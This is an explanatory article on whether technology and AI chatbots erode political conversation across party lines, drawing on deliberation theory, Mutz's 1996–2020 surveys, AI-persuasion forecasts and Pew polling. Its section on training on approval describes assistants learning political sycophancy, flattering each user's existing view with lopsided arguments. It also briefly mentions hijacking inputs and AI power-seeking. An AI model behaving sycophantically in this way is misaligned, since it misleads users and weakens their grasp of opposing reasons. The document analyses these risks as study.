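# AI, Political Conversation and the Capacity of Societies to Deliberate and Cooperate

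## What the claim says and how it can be tested

*Cross-cutting discussion* is political conversation between people who hold opposing views. Many writers believe that communication technologies have been replacing it with *like-minded discussion*, political conversation among people who largely agree. They argue that this makes a society less able to decide and act together. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) raised a form of this concern about commercial mass media in 1962. Others later applied it to social media, and it now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly chatbots. Most of the research on the question is American, so "the other side" usually means the other of two parties.

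### Deliberation and cooperation

*Deliberation* is discussion in which people weigh reasons for and against a collective choice, including the reasons of those who disagree. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson set four requirements for a deliberative democracy. Citizens and their representatives must give one another reasons for the laws they want to impose. Those reasons must make sense to the people who hear them, which excludes private revelation. The discussion must lead to a decision that binds everyone for a while, which excludes talk shows and academic seminars. The decision must also stay open to challenge, since later evidence may show that it was a mistake.

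Their running example, the American debate over invading Iraq in 2002 and 2003, falls well short of this standard. Each side suspected that the other's reasons were a cover for party politics, and the invasion cut the debate short. But the government had committed itself to reasons for invading, including Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, and its critics could still dispute those reasons after the war.

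*Cooperation* means acting together for a shared benefit when each side could gain by holding back. Suppose ten households can each pay $100 towards a flood wall, and every $100 spent prevents $300 of damage, with the saving split equally among the ten. A household that pays gets back only $30 from its own $100, so it is $70 better off keeping its money, whatever its neighbours do. If all ten pay, each spends $100 and saves $300. Households that expect the others to hold back will probably do the same, and distrust between political camps could leave both worse off in this way.

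People can deliberate or cooperate without doing both. Neighbours can clear snow from a shared road with no debate, and a parliament can argue well and then pass nothing. Gutmann and Thompson do not expect deliberation usually to produce agreement, but they think it can still help people cooperate. They ask opponents to justify their positions in the way that conflicts least with the other side's views, so that both can keep working together on other issues. For example, someone who thought the invasion of Iraq was wrong could still help to rebuild the country. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) combines the two abilities into "collective self-determination", a society's ability to form shared judgments about its common problems and act on them through institutions that it can hold to account.

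### Why opponents matter

Habermas's 1962 book, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, traces the rise and fall of the public sphere, the places and media in which citizens talk about public affairs. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* summarizes the book, people in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe learned to argue about the common good through coffee shops, newspapers, literary journals and public meetings. Large corporations and media owners later learned to manufacture opinion, and citizens who had argued with one another became consumers with private interests.

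That account explains why talk matters, but the case for talking with opponents in particular is that they help people correct their errors. Sixty years later, Habermas (2022) wrote in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* that "To argue is to contradict." People revise their beliefs when others are free to disagree, and they could not learn without criticism from each other. He does not expect argument to end in consensus, but it does require people to agree on the constitution, so that the losers accept a result for the time being, and to see their adversaries as opponents and no longer as enemies.

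Habermas's complaint about social media follows from this. Platforms let any reader publish without the editors who used to select and check material, and users can then close themselves off in circles where nobody contradicts them. He offers much of this as conjecture and calls it an open question whether the change in media use has affected the quality of public debate.

The American political scientist Diana Mutz has put arguments of this kind into a form that surveys can test. *Facilitating Communication Across Lines of Political Difference* (Mutz and Martin, 2001) lists three benefits of encountering opposing views and credits them to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. People who hear the other side may find its view better and adopt it. If they keep their own view, they understand it better for having seen it challenged. If their side loses the vote, they know that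 the winners had reasons, which makes the result easier to accept. Mutz and Martin point out that none of this strictly requires a conversation. A newspaper that reports both sides might provide some of the same benefits, so people could talk less with opponents and still hear their views.

*The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere* (Mutz, 2025), which compares Americans' discussion partners in 1996 and 2020, adds *political tolerance* to these benefits. Political tolerance is the willingness to grant civil liberties to groups one dislikes. Only people who object to a movement can show this tolerance, for example by being willing to let it hold a rally. Conversation might help by acquainting people with the legitimate reasons behind a view they reject. Mutz also sees a drawback to talking with people who disagree. Like-minded company encourages people to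 vote and campaign, while doubts and the fear of offending friends can hold them back.

### Four links

Mutz (2008), in *Is Deliberative Democracy a Falsifiable Theory?*, explains why the argument for conversation is hard to refute as a whole. Theorists have attached so many conditions to deliberation, from civility and equal speaking time to a binding consensus, that whenever a discussion does no good, somebody can reply that it was not real deliberation. She proposes breaking the theory into small, testable claims that each link one or two features of a discussion to a particular result. She also insists on separating whether people deliberate from whether deliberating does them any good, a distinction that writers often blur. People could learn something from talk that no theorist would call deliberation, such as a conversation overheard at work, while a discussion that met every standard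 could change nobody.

The argument about technology comes apart in the same way, into four links:

1. Conversation across political divides has declined.
2. Communication technology caused the decline.
3. Losing such conversation weakens tolerance and cooperation.
4. AI tools will make this worse.

A claim of decline needs an earlier period to compare with the present. According to Mutz, most scholars regard the public sphere as an ideal and do not think any actual period lived up to it, so a comparison with a golden age of reasoned debate proves little. Answers to the same question in surveys from two different dates are better evidence. If the answers show no decline, there is none on that measure to attribute to technology, and if they do show one, it may have another cause. For example, Mutz and Martin describe how people who choose a neighbourhood for its schools, golf course or food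 co-op end up among others who chose it for similar reasons and who often vote as they do.

Whether a decline in conversation between political opponents would do harm is a separate question. People may talk less with opponents, but if such talk never did much for tolerance, the loss is no great cause for alarm. It is also possible that such talk does a great deal of good and is as common as ever.

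The forecast about AI depends less on the other links than it seems to. AI tools could begin a decline that earlier media did not cause. They could also set people against each other without displacing any conversation, for instance through persuasion. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear that assistants tuned to please will harden users' beliefs in private, though they grant that the same systems could present an opponent's case in terms a user finds compelling.

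### Disagreement, dislike, avoidance and incivility

"Polarization" can mean disagreement on policy, such as whether taxes should be higher or lower. It can also mean *affective polarization*, which is disliking the other party's supporters more than one's own. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, a 2019 review by Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, treats this animosity as a new type of division, distinct from the older one over issues. Avoidance is a behavior in which people stay away from opponents, or see them but don't discuss politics. Incivility concerns the manner in which people treat each other, such as with insults and mockery, and people can be uncivil to those they broadly agree with.

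Two hypothetical neighbours, Ruth and Dale, run a school committee together. Ruth votes Democratic, Dale votes Republican, and each has a low opinion of the other's party and most of its voters. They disagree about national taxes but mostly agree about the school. They are polite to each other, and when they differ over whether to mend the roof or the heating first, they go through the reasons and settle it. They are cooperating, because each gives up evenings when they could leave the work to the other, and they are deliberating when they discuss the repairs. But they never talk about national politics. Ruth would therefore not name Dale in a survey about whom she discusses politics with, and her answers about her feelings towards Republicans would not show that the committee works.

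Other combinations are just as easy to find. Two brothers may shout about immigration every Thanksgiving and still be fond of each other. A woman may agree with most of the other party's policies but not want to have its voters over for dinner.

These distinctions matter when judging what harm the loss of conversation might do, because different features of a conversation could serve different ends. Mutz suggests in her 2008 essay that civility is probably necessary to make people more willing to compromise, but much less so if the aim is only to make each person's opinions consistent. She also raises the possibility that an exchange full of both reasons and insults leaves people worse off than no exchange.

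### Thermometers, discussion partners and effect sizes

The usual measure of affective polarization is the *feeling thermometer*, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on which people rate a group. Researchers often subtract a person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own. If Ruth, a Democrat, rates Democrats 75 and Republicans 20, her gap is 55. The gap would widen to 65 if her rating of Republicans fell to 10 or her rating of Democrats rose to 85, so it helps to see both ratings. The wording of the question also matters, because many surveys ask about "the Republican Party", and people who give it a low rating may be thinking more of its politicians than of its ordinary supporters.

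To measure conversation, researchers ask people to name their discussion partners. Mutz asked survey respondents for the first names or initials of up to three people with whom they talked most about politics, then for each person's party, preferred candidate and general agreement with the respondent. These answers were used to classify each partner as like-minded, opposed or neutral. The wording of the question affects the results here too. Mutz and Martin note that some surveys ask with whom people discuss "important matters", and respondents tend to name relatives and close friends. When asked about politics, they name more acquaintances, who are more likely to disagree with them.

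Such lists give both the number of opponents a person talks with and their share of that person's conversation partners, and the share can change even when the number does not. If a man names one opponent and one ally in the first survey, and one opponent and two allies in the second, he still has one opponent, but opponents have fallen from half of his partners to a third. Whether his conversation with opponents has declined depends on which measure one thinks matters.

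Experiments report their results on all sorts of scales, and the *standardized effect size*, written *d*, makes them comparable. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Suppose 500 people talk for half an hour with a supporter of the other party while 500 others talk about their holidays. Afterwards the first group rates the other party's supporters at 34 degrees on average and the second at 30. Suppose also that the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of one person's rating from the average, is 20 degrees in both groups. Then

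*d* = (34 − 30) / 20 = 0.2

If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group is now warmer than about 58 percent of the second group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A difference of 0.16 points on a four-point trust scale with a standard deviation of 0.8 also gives an effect size of 0.2, so the measure allows comparisons between results on different scales. It doesn't measure how long an effect lasts.

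### Correlations and experiments

A *correlation* means only that two things go together. If people who talk mostly with like-minded partners are also less tolerant, those conversations may have made them less tolerant, or, as Mutz warns, intolerant people may have sought out like-minded partners. Adjusting for age, education and similar factors narrows the possible explanations but does not show which way the effect runs.

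A *natural experiment* uses an accident of geography, timing or rules in place of random assignment. For example, a hill may block a radio signal from reaching one village but not the next. If the villages are otherwise alike, a difference in how their people come to treat each other is probably due at least partly to the radio, but the researcher has to defend the assumption that they are alike.

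In a *randomized experiment*, the researcher uses chance to decide who gets the treatment. This makes the groups alike on average at the start, in temperament and party as well as age, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment is the likely cause. However, this control makes experiments less realistic. Gastil (2018) argues in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* that no realistic experiment can capture the full complexity of deliberative theory. An experiment that changes what a few thousand people see on a social platform also leaves the rest of the country unchanged, so it cannot settle what would happen if what everyone sees changed at once.

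A well-sampled survey, repeated with the same questions, is enough to show whether conversation has declined. Claims about causes and harms require random assignment or a convincing natural experiment. The forecast about AI is harder to test than either. Researchers can measure how a chatbot affects people when it is instructed to calm or provoke them, but they cannot randomly assign what companies will build or what the public will choose to use. Much of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' pessimism depends on those choices, because they doubt that the market will favour an assistant that challenges its users.

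## Arguments that AI tools could divide societies

Two detailed arguments that AI could split societies into closed camps date from 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. According to both, if software gets much better at changing minds, political and religious groups may use it to keep their members, and groups whose members can't be persuaded by outsiders will struggle to agree on anything. Writers in 2026 have described other ways AI could lead to a similar result that don't depend on persuasion. Most of this is conjecture, and there is a serious objection to each step.

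### Persuaders and defences

A *persuasion tool* is a system that uses data or AI to change what people believe or want. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lists six kinds, most of which already existed in some form. "Analyzers" test messages on different audiences, as campaigns do with focus groups. "Feeders" choose what people see, as the software behind a news feed or search engine does. Chatbots talk to people directly. "Coaches" read a conversation and advise a human persuader what to say next. The two more exotic kinds are drugs that make people suggestible and inputs that hijack an AI system. An attacker could find such inputs by experimenting on a stolen copy of the system.

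People resist propaganda partly by learning to recognize it. In the past they had time to learn, because propagandists were slow to find out what worked and often couldn't be sure. Kokotajlo expects software to learn much faster, from millions of conversations as they happen. He imagines a system discovering that a certain type of person gets flustered when challenged to justify dismissing an argument. If the system then expressed sympathy and changed the subject, half of these people would agree with the argument a week later, compared with a tenth otherwise. No human persuader has enough data to discover such a tactic. Small gains can also matter, because a message that spreads 10 percent better at each round of sharing reaches about 2.6 times as many people after ten rounds.

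Kokotajlo's own forecast is milder than his examples. He expects persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, so that public reasoning gets worse, but not massively. He gives a 5 percent chance that this problem will prove more important than AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

It isn't obvious that persuasion deserves to be singled out in this way. Education also changes how people argue and what they value, and few would call a better-educated public a threat. The risk depends on how good people are at persuading compared with how good they are at checking claims, and AI could improve both. For example, a journalist with a capable model can trace a false quotation faster than one without. The argument therefore needs a reason why AI would improve persuasion more than checking.

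### Thirty million conversations

The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes supplies such a reason in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021): persuasion is unusually easy to train. A developer who wants to know whether a system has persuaded someone can ask that person. A developer who wants to know whether it has explained something correctly needs an expert to check. Barnes works out what it would cost to pay people $20 an hour to chat with an AI system and then report their opinions. A budget of $100 million buys five million hours, and each hour holds six ten-minute chats:

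$100,000,000 ÷ $20 per hour × 6 chats per hour = 30,000,000 chats

That sum covers wages but not computing, yet it is still small for the industries that might want the result. By Barnes's figures, companies spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020, or 4,000 times as much. The method's weakness is that people's answers straight after a chat may not reflect what they really believe, or what they will believe in a month. Follow-up surveys would help, but they would add to the cost.

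A bigger obstacle, which Barnes raises herself, is that people are hard to persuade. Because our ancestors gained from manipulating others and lost by being gullible, evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change what a person does about anything important. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people look for signs that a speaker is unreliable or does not have their interests at heart, and that this is one reason propaganda and advertising usually achieve so little. Consistent with this, only about 5 percent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and Barnes found mostly small effects in studies of propaganda.

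She replies that persuaders have lacked time. A canvasser gets a few minutes with a voter, while a spouse gets years and probably has far more influence, although good data on this are scarce. An AI companion, tutor or assistant could spend as much time with each of millions of people as a spouse does. It would not need superhuman skill to persuade them, and after six months they would be familiar with it.

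Barnes sets three benchmarks. For each, she estimates the probability that about $100 million of dedicated work, on top of general progress in AI, would make the benchmark achievable at least a year before AI systems can plan strategically over long periods. Once AI systems can do that, she would worry more about them seeking power for themselves.

| Benchmark | What happens to about half of the people who try it | Probability |
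|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | They talk to the system, knowing that it may lie, and then trust it above other sources for the next few days | 15% |
| Companion | After some months they feel attached to it, and it sways their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They consult it ahead of friends on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

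Barnes calls these numbers "very made-up" and estimates that the whole threat is perhaps a tenth the size of more standard alignment failures. The two lower benchmarks are more worrying for political conversation because they rely on trust built up over months, which people's evolved wariness does least to prevent. But they also require people to accept political opinions from a product. In Barnes's optimistic scenario, the public has very little tolerance for that, and assistants are trained to avoid controversial topics.

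The danger may not depend on AI companions. A comment on Barnes's essay describes a more mundane future in which people still do the writing and censoring, but AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective. The commenter thought this would be enough to make the ideologies with the best tools spread and become more dogmatic.

### Training on approval

AI tools could also divide societies without anyone trying to persuade anyone. Developers train assistants partly on users' ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In the scenario that Barnes labels central, assistants get their best ratings on contentious topics by giving strong arguments for the user's current view and weak ones for the other side, so they learn to do this more. This is a political form of *sycophancy*, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user. Two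 neighbours who asked about gun control from opposite sides would each end up with stronger arguments for their own view and a worse understanding of the other's. Without noticing, they would both miss the benefit that Mill saw in hearing a view challenged.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this process "belief reinforcement". They concede that fears about "filter bubbles", in which software shows people only what they already agree with, have been overstated for earlier media, and that people's online news is less segregated by ideology than their face-to-face interactions. They expect chatbots to be different for three reasons. A chatbot can respond to a user's particular doubts as they come up. It can tailor its case to one person, whereas a partisan channel has to address a whole audience. And if it remembers earlier conversations, it can become more accommodating to the user over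 the months.

Even so, they say the process becomes a problem for society only if memory and personalization are widely used, companies gain more from keeping users than from correcting them, and assistants replace or supplement sources that used to expose people to disagreement. The last condition is the least certain. Someone who gives up a partisan talk show for a chatbot may well hear more of the other side, even if the chatbot flatters them.

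People can lose contact with other views even if their AI assistant doesn't flatter them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) points out that an assistant designed for convenience might give its user only the quickest route to an answer. For example, someone who used to come across an irritating editorial while looking up train times would now see only the train times.

### Factions that shield their members

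AI tools could divide societies if groups adopt them. Kokotajlo expects groups to use them both to win converts and to fortify existing members against rival ideas. A group could use its own chat logs and emails to learn what keeps its members loyal. Many people might sign up willingly. In her pessimistic scenario, Barnes imagines a virtual preacher who helps believers keep their faith, and a coach who advises users on how to be anti-racist and when to call out their friends.

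Movements that work hardest at spreading and keeping their beliefs have always had an advantage, but it has been limited because children come to disagree with their parents, converts lapse, and doctrines change as they pass from person to person. Good persuasion tools would prevent much of this. Kokotajlo expects fewer and more powerful ideologies, with fewer breakaway sects. Barnes fears "isolated ideological clades" (a clade is a branch of a family tree) that cooperate poorly and cannot reflect together on moral questions. Fear would speed up this separation, because people who believe the other side's AI can manipulate them have a good reason to keep themselves and their children away from anything it produces.

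A table with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Each of two factions can leave its members open to conversation with outsiders or shield them from it. When both stay open, shared discussion is worth 6 points to each, because it helps them notice mistakes and reach agreements. Each faction that shields its members reduces that value by 3 points for each side but gains 4 points in loyalty for itself.

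| | B stays open | B shields |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays open** | A: 6, B: 6 | A: 3, B: 7 |
| **A shields** | A: 7, B: 3 | A: 4, B: 4 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by shielding, and the same is true for B. Both therefore shield and get 4 points each, when they could have had 6 each if neither had shielded. This is the same problem as the flood wall, with shared discussion in place of the wall.

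The argument requires AI to raise the gain from shielding above what the faction itself loses by it. If shielding brought only 2 points of loyalty, a faction that shielded alone would get 5 points instead of 6, and both factions would do better to stay open. The table also leaves out forces that work against shielding. A party that wants to win elections has to talk to people who don't yet support it. Factions deal with each other year after year and can punish or reward each other's conduct. Members have ties outside the faction through work and marriage, and they can leave. The table also treats each faction as a single decision-maker, though its leaders may collect most of the loyalty while ordinary members bear most of the loss.

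Equal access to the tools would not necessarily prevent division. The two factions in the table are exactly equal and still get stuck. Equal tools might prevent either side from conquering the other, but each could still close itself off. Kokotajlo accepts that if each side's persuasion cancelled out the other's, the balance of power between ideologies might not change, but he thinks equal access is unlikely because bigger movements have more money and data.

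Making AI systems faithfully do what their users want would do little to prevent division. The forum post *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* imagines the United States in 2028, when supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement, the far left and people in the middle typically use different models, each with a matching worldview. The scenario assumes that developers have broadly solved alignment. The author expects the real future to mix good effects with bad.

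### The same words, different beliefs

Some of the 2026 arguments warn of what looks like the opposite problem, that AI could lead everyone to think alike. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that training models to be helpful and inoffensive also narrows the range of ideas they express. When officials, journalists and voters all draft and summarize with a few similar models, fewer ways of describing a problem reach the public. They call this "belief homogenization". They focus less on whether AI changes people's positions than on how it frames issues, since research on older media found more influence over which issues people notice and how they describe them than over which side they take. For example, if most assistants treated high rents as a shortage of building land, a town might hardly discuss wages or second homes.

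A shared vocabulary can help people cooperate, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues grant that some standardization is useful. But it harms deliberation, which needs competing reasons. A slant is also harder to notice in a chatbot than in a newspaper. Rival papers can publicly attack a misleading front page, whereas a chatbot's answers are spread across many private conversations that others cannot see or rebut. Competition might correct the problem, because researchers want models that produce new ideas and companies will try to sell them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues agree, but they expect that pressure to be weak in government communications, legal work and everyday conversation, where people prefer safe and consistent answers.

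They see homogenization and reinforcement as compatible, since people could come to argue in the same phrases while their beliefs drift apart. Either process would weaken collective self-determination, which depends partly on citizens being able to form, contest and revise their views.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) groups the dangers into persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops. Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to an outside aid, such as a shopping list. The worry is that people will let AI form their opinions in the same way. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) separates assisted offloading, where the AI system offers reasons and comparisons that the user works through, from automated offloading, where the user is much less involved. Assisted offloading can prepare people well for deliberation, but automated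 offloading leaves them with opinions they can't defend to a neighbour because they never knew the reasons.

Some experimental evidence supports the general worry about lost skills. Earlier evidence came largely from surveys and interviews, but *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of randomized trials in which people who had used AI gave up sooner and did worse when working without it. Giving up sooner on a task is quite different from losing the ability to weigh a political argument, though, and it is still a guess that one leads to the other.

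In the feedback loop, models learn from what people write and do, people increasingly write and decide with the help of models, and the next models learn from the result. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) explains that developers cannot break the loop by keeping machine-written text out of their training data, because models have already influenced the people whose behaviour the data record. It warns of a "monoculture of advice", in which a whole population makes its decisions from similar inputs. Yang and colleagues write that such loops already make ideas more alike, but only that they may lead to fragmentation, so on their account there is more evidence for sameness than for division. They also expect the three mechanisms to strengthen each other, which is plausible, since a person who has stopped checking claims should be easier to mislead.

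### Truth, adaptation and false alarms

Persuasion tools might improve public debate. If every side has software that finds the best arguments for its position, the side that is right should have better arguments. Kokotajlo considers this possible but unlikely, because two decades of widespread internet use and growing data do not seem to him to have improved debate. He thinks it might work in particular areas if people set good rules for the debate.

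Forethought, a research organization that has mapped both good and bad outcomes, gives more weight to tools that help readers. Software could trace a claim to its source or highlight persuasive but misleading rhetoric. Politicians would respond with subtler language, but sources are hard to fake, so readers might still be better off. Forethought also lists natural limits on how bad things can get. People can be persuaded only so far, and they can compare what they hear with events and with what people say in other countries. A regime or movement that distorts the truth also needs human helpers, who may refuse. AI could weaken each of these limits by replacing the helpers and by mediating people's access to outside sources. Forethought concludes that either outcome is possible, and that the early direction matters because people who reason well are better at choosing tools that help them reason.

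Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI may leave societies years to make an adjustment that used to take decades, and that it may weaken the institutions that have to adjust. They accept that institutions developed new procedures after the printing press and the internet. Their argument depends on a forecast of how fast AI will change politics, and it is much stronger if AI changes political habits as fast as it changes software.

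Barnes has a more general reason for doubt, which is her impression that most people who have feared a decline in public reasoning have been wrong. For example, she says social media probably does not increase polarization. She therefore wants stronger evidence than usual before accepting the new fear. This counts particularly against Kokotajlo, who supports his argument with his sense that public reasoning had deteriorated over the previous decade or so. Past false alarms don't prove that the next one is false, and Barnes went on to take the risk seriously. But plausible mechanisms are easy to propose. Kokotajlo's "feeders" had been choosing people's news for years when he wrote, and anyone could have argued in 2005 that they would leave Americans talking politics only with their own side.

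## Surveys of who talks politics with whom

Two surveys by Mutz found that Americans named about as many political opponents among their conversation partners in 2020 as in 1996, while conversation between people who agree increased. Other surveys have found more people breaking off political conversations or keeping their opinions to themselves. Most of these findings are compatible with hers because they concern different behaviour and, in one important case, later years.

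### The same questions in 1996 and 2020

Mutz asked two random samples of American adults the same questions in the same order. She ran both surveys the same number of weeks before a presidential election, since people talk about politics more as one approaches. Respondents could name up to three discussion partners, and the 2020 survey changed the wording only to make clear that these could include people they knew from the internet.

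Between 1996 and 2020, the average number of discussion partners people named rose from 1.66 to 2.01, and the share who named nobody fell from 24 to 13 percent. Most of the rise in the average came from this drop in people with no partner. Dividing each average by the share of people who named somebody gives about 2.2 partners per person in 1996 and 2.3 in 2020. If people who named somebody had still averaged 2.2 in 2020, the overall average would have risen by about two-thirds as much as it did. People who had partners also talked politics with them somewhat more often than before.

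Almost all of the growth was in like-minded partners. The number of neutral partners fell, and the number of opponents rose so slightly that the change could easily be chance. Some of the shift from neutral to like-minded may reflect a change in perception, because respondents judged their partners' politics themselves. Mutz suggests that when people read political meaning into someone's choice of coffee or car, fewer acquaintances seem neutral.

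Everyone was interviewed by telephone in 1996, but by 2020 that was no longer the best way to reach a random sample. Mutz therefore randomly assigned the people who could be interviewed either way, half to the telephone and half to an online form. The telephone group named 2.20 partners on average, more than the sample as a whole, so the move online made the growth look smaller than it was.

Only 2 percent of the discussion partners people named in 2020 came from social media or elsewhere online. Mutz therefore warns against treating arguments on social platforms as typical of how Americans discuss politics. Online arguments had not replaced conversation with relatives, friends and colleagues, though technology could still influence those conversations, since people can bring up what they read on their phones.

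### One opponent among three

Suppose that in 1996 Ruth, the Democrat on the school committee, talked politics with her Republican uncle and her Democratic sister. By 2020 she also talks politics with a Democrat she met in a book club.

| Ruth's partners | 1996 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 1 | 1 |
| Allies | 1 | 2 |
| Opponents as a share of partners | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Opponents minus allies | 0 | −1 |

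The last row is a simplified version of Mutz's index of cross-cutting discussion, which runs from −3 for people whose partners overwhelmingly agree with them to +3 for people whose partners overwhelmingly disagree. Ruth's score falls although she hasn't lost touch with anyone. The national average fell in the same way between 1996 and 2020, as people added partners who agreed with them while the number who disagreed stayed the same.

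Whether Ruth is worse off depends on what the conversations are for. Her uncle can still make the case for a Republican tax plan if she wants to hear it. But she now hears her own side's views from two people and objections from one, so her side's views may come to seem obvious.

The surveys let people list only three names. If Ruth made two more Democratic friends and talked politics with them more than with her uncle, he would drop off her list even if she still phoned him every Sunday. This would have happened more often in 2020, when people had more discussion partners, so the surveys may understate how many opponents people were talking to by then. That makes a hidden decline less likely.

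Women's networks were more cross-cutting than men's in 1996 but less so by 2020, because women had gained many more like-minded partners. Democrats also moved further towards like-minded discussion than Republicans did, for the same reason.

### Tolerance, reasons and turnout

Political tolerance fell about 9 percent from its 1996 level, which Mutz describes as relatively small. In her earlier work she had expected tolerance to depend on how many opponents a person talked to. She now writes that her "previous emphasis on oppositional discussion appears to have been misplaced." In the new analysis, which counts opponents and allies separately, the number of allies predicts tolerance better. Among people with the same number of opponents, those with more like-minded partners were less tolerant.

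Researchers disagree about whether Americans have become less tolerant. *Free speech?*, a Washington University in St. Louis summary of research on self-censorship, states that political intolerance has declined. The answer depends on which groups a survey asks about. According to Mutz, studies using the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, mostly measure tolerance of left-leaning groups, but Americans now more often name right-leaning groups as the most threatening. A Democrat who would let a communist hold a rally but not a far-right militia would therefore look tolerant in those studies. Mutz's own measure asks about groups the respondent dislikes, which is closer to what tolerance means.

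Mutz also asked people for reasons on both sides of three political issues, and coders counted the legitimate reasons. By 2020 people could give many more reasons for their own positions than in 1996, but hardly any more for opposing positions, so the gap between the two more than doubled. The gap grew most among people with like-minded networks and was about the same as in 1996 among people with the most cross-cutting networks.

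On the issues, people still knew the other side's arguments and had gained many more for their own. The results for presidential candidates are less encouraging, because people gave fewer reasons for supporting the opposing candidate than they had in 1996. Part of that decline may reflect the candidates themselves, since explaining a vote for Donald Trump or Joe Biden is a different task from explaining one for Bill Clinton or Bob Dole. Mutz adds that people in a polarized country may know the reasons but be unwilling to admit it.

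In both years, as Mutz expected, people whose networks leaned towards agreement were more likely to say they would vote, even after she adjusted for network size. National turnout rose from 52 percent in 1996 to over 66 percent in 2020, although easier postal voting probably helped. She concludes that enthusiasm for taking part and tolerance of opponents, both of which people want from citizens, thrive in different kinds of networks, so a country can gain one while losing some of the other.

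This trade-off narrows when Mutz counts allies and opponents separately. People who talk politics with more allies are more likely to vote and tend to be less tolerant, but the number of opponents has no clear relation to voting. Her results therefore give little reason to expect that someone who starts talking politics with an opponent will stop voting or become much more tolerant.

Mutz suggests that Americans might do better to talk less about politics with people who agree with them than to seek out more opponents. Most people say they want to avoid difficult conversations with opponents anyway. She thinks shorter campaigns might help reduce like-minded talk. But her advice would work only if such talk makes people less tolerant. She ran no experiment in 2020 to test that, and intolerant people may just prefer like-minded company.

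### Two dates and a pandemic

Two surveys cannot show what happened between them. The number of opponents might have risen until 2010 and fallen afterwards, or one of the two years might have been unusual. Mutz thinks this is unlikely because social circles change slowly, mostly when people move house, change jobs or have children, and Americans have been moving less.

The second survey also took place in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. Mutz argues that lockdowns should have reduced the number of discussion partners by keeping people apart, yet the number rose. When she leaves out relatives, whom people were less likely to avoid, she still finds larger networks and a shift towards like-minded discussion. This only partly rules out an effect of the pandemic, because it also gave people new political subjects, such as masks and school closures, and neighbours who had never discussed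 an election may have discussed those.

Mutz's finding of no decline is also uncertain because the sampling method changed from random telephone numbers to random addresses, and she did not weight the answers to make the two samples match the population. Her data end in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether chatbots have since replaced any human partners.

### People who break off contact

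In December 2025, 56 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had at some point stopped talking to someone about political and election news because of something that person said, up from 45 percent in September 2024. The share was highest among liberal Democrats, at 77 percent, and lowest among moderate and liberal Republicans, at 46 percent, according to Pew's *Why Americans discuss the news* (February 2026). College graduates were more likely to have done this than people whose education ended with high school, and people over 65 were more likely than those under 30.

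Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 184 December 2025 Final Topline* (2026) also gives earlier figures of 45 percent in 2019 and 42 percent in 2020. The question asks whether this has *ever* happened, so anyone who answers yes once should keep answering yes. The small dip in 2020 suggests that forgetting and chance can move the result by a few points, but the 11-point rise is much harder to explain that way.

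A rise of 11 points is also large for 15 months. In 2024, 55 percent said they had never broken off such a conversation, and about one in five of them would have to have done so for the first time during that period. That is possible, because the period included a presidential election and most of the first year of Trump's second term. But some people may have become more willing to describe an old quarrel in those terms.

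A yes to this question can reflect a minor change. It covers a man who no longer discusses elections with his brother but still goes fishing with him, and a woman who once stopped replying to a stranger on Facebook. The other person might be in the same party. In the same survey, 76 percent of Americans said they still talked about the news at least sometimes, including 28 percent who did so extremely or very often. (A chart in Pew Research Center's report shows 23 percent instead of 28 because it omits the 5 percent who answered "extremely often".) Three-quarters mostly talked about the news in person, and 59 percent said these conversations at least sometimes changed their opinion on an issue.

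*Political breakups* (Güngör and Ditto, 2026) combines four datasets covering 3,791 people and finds that 37 percent of Americans in April 2025 had lost a friend, relative, partner or other contact over political differences. According to UC Irvine's *Losing relationships over politics*, 62 percent of those people had lost a friend and 40 percent a family member, but only 10 percent a romantic partner. Friends may be especially easy to lose because they are close enough to learn each other's politics but have no children or mortgage to keep them together.

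The figures are lower when a survey asks only about people who ended a relationship themselves. The Survey Center on American Life and Verasight's *Most Americans don't mind if close friends belong to a different party* (2026) both did this:

| Survey | What counts | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Ever stopped talking to someone about political news | 56% |
| Güngör and Ditto | Ever lost a relationship over political differences | 37% |
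| Survey Center on American Life | Ended a friendship over politics | 15% |
| Verasight | Ended a relationship because of different political views | 11% |

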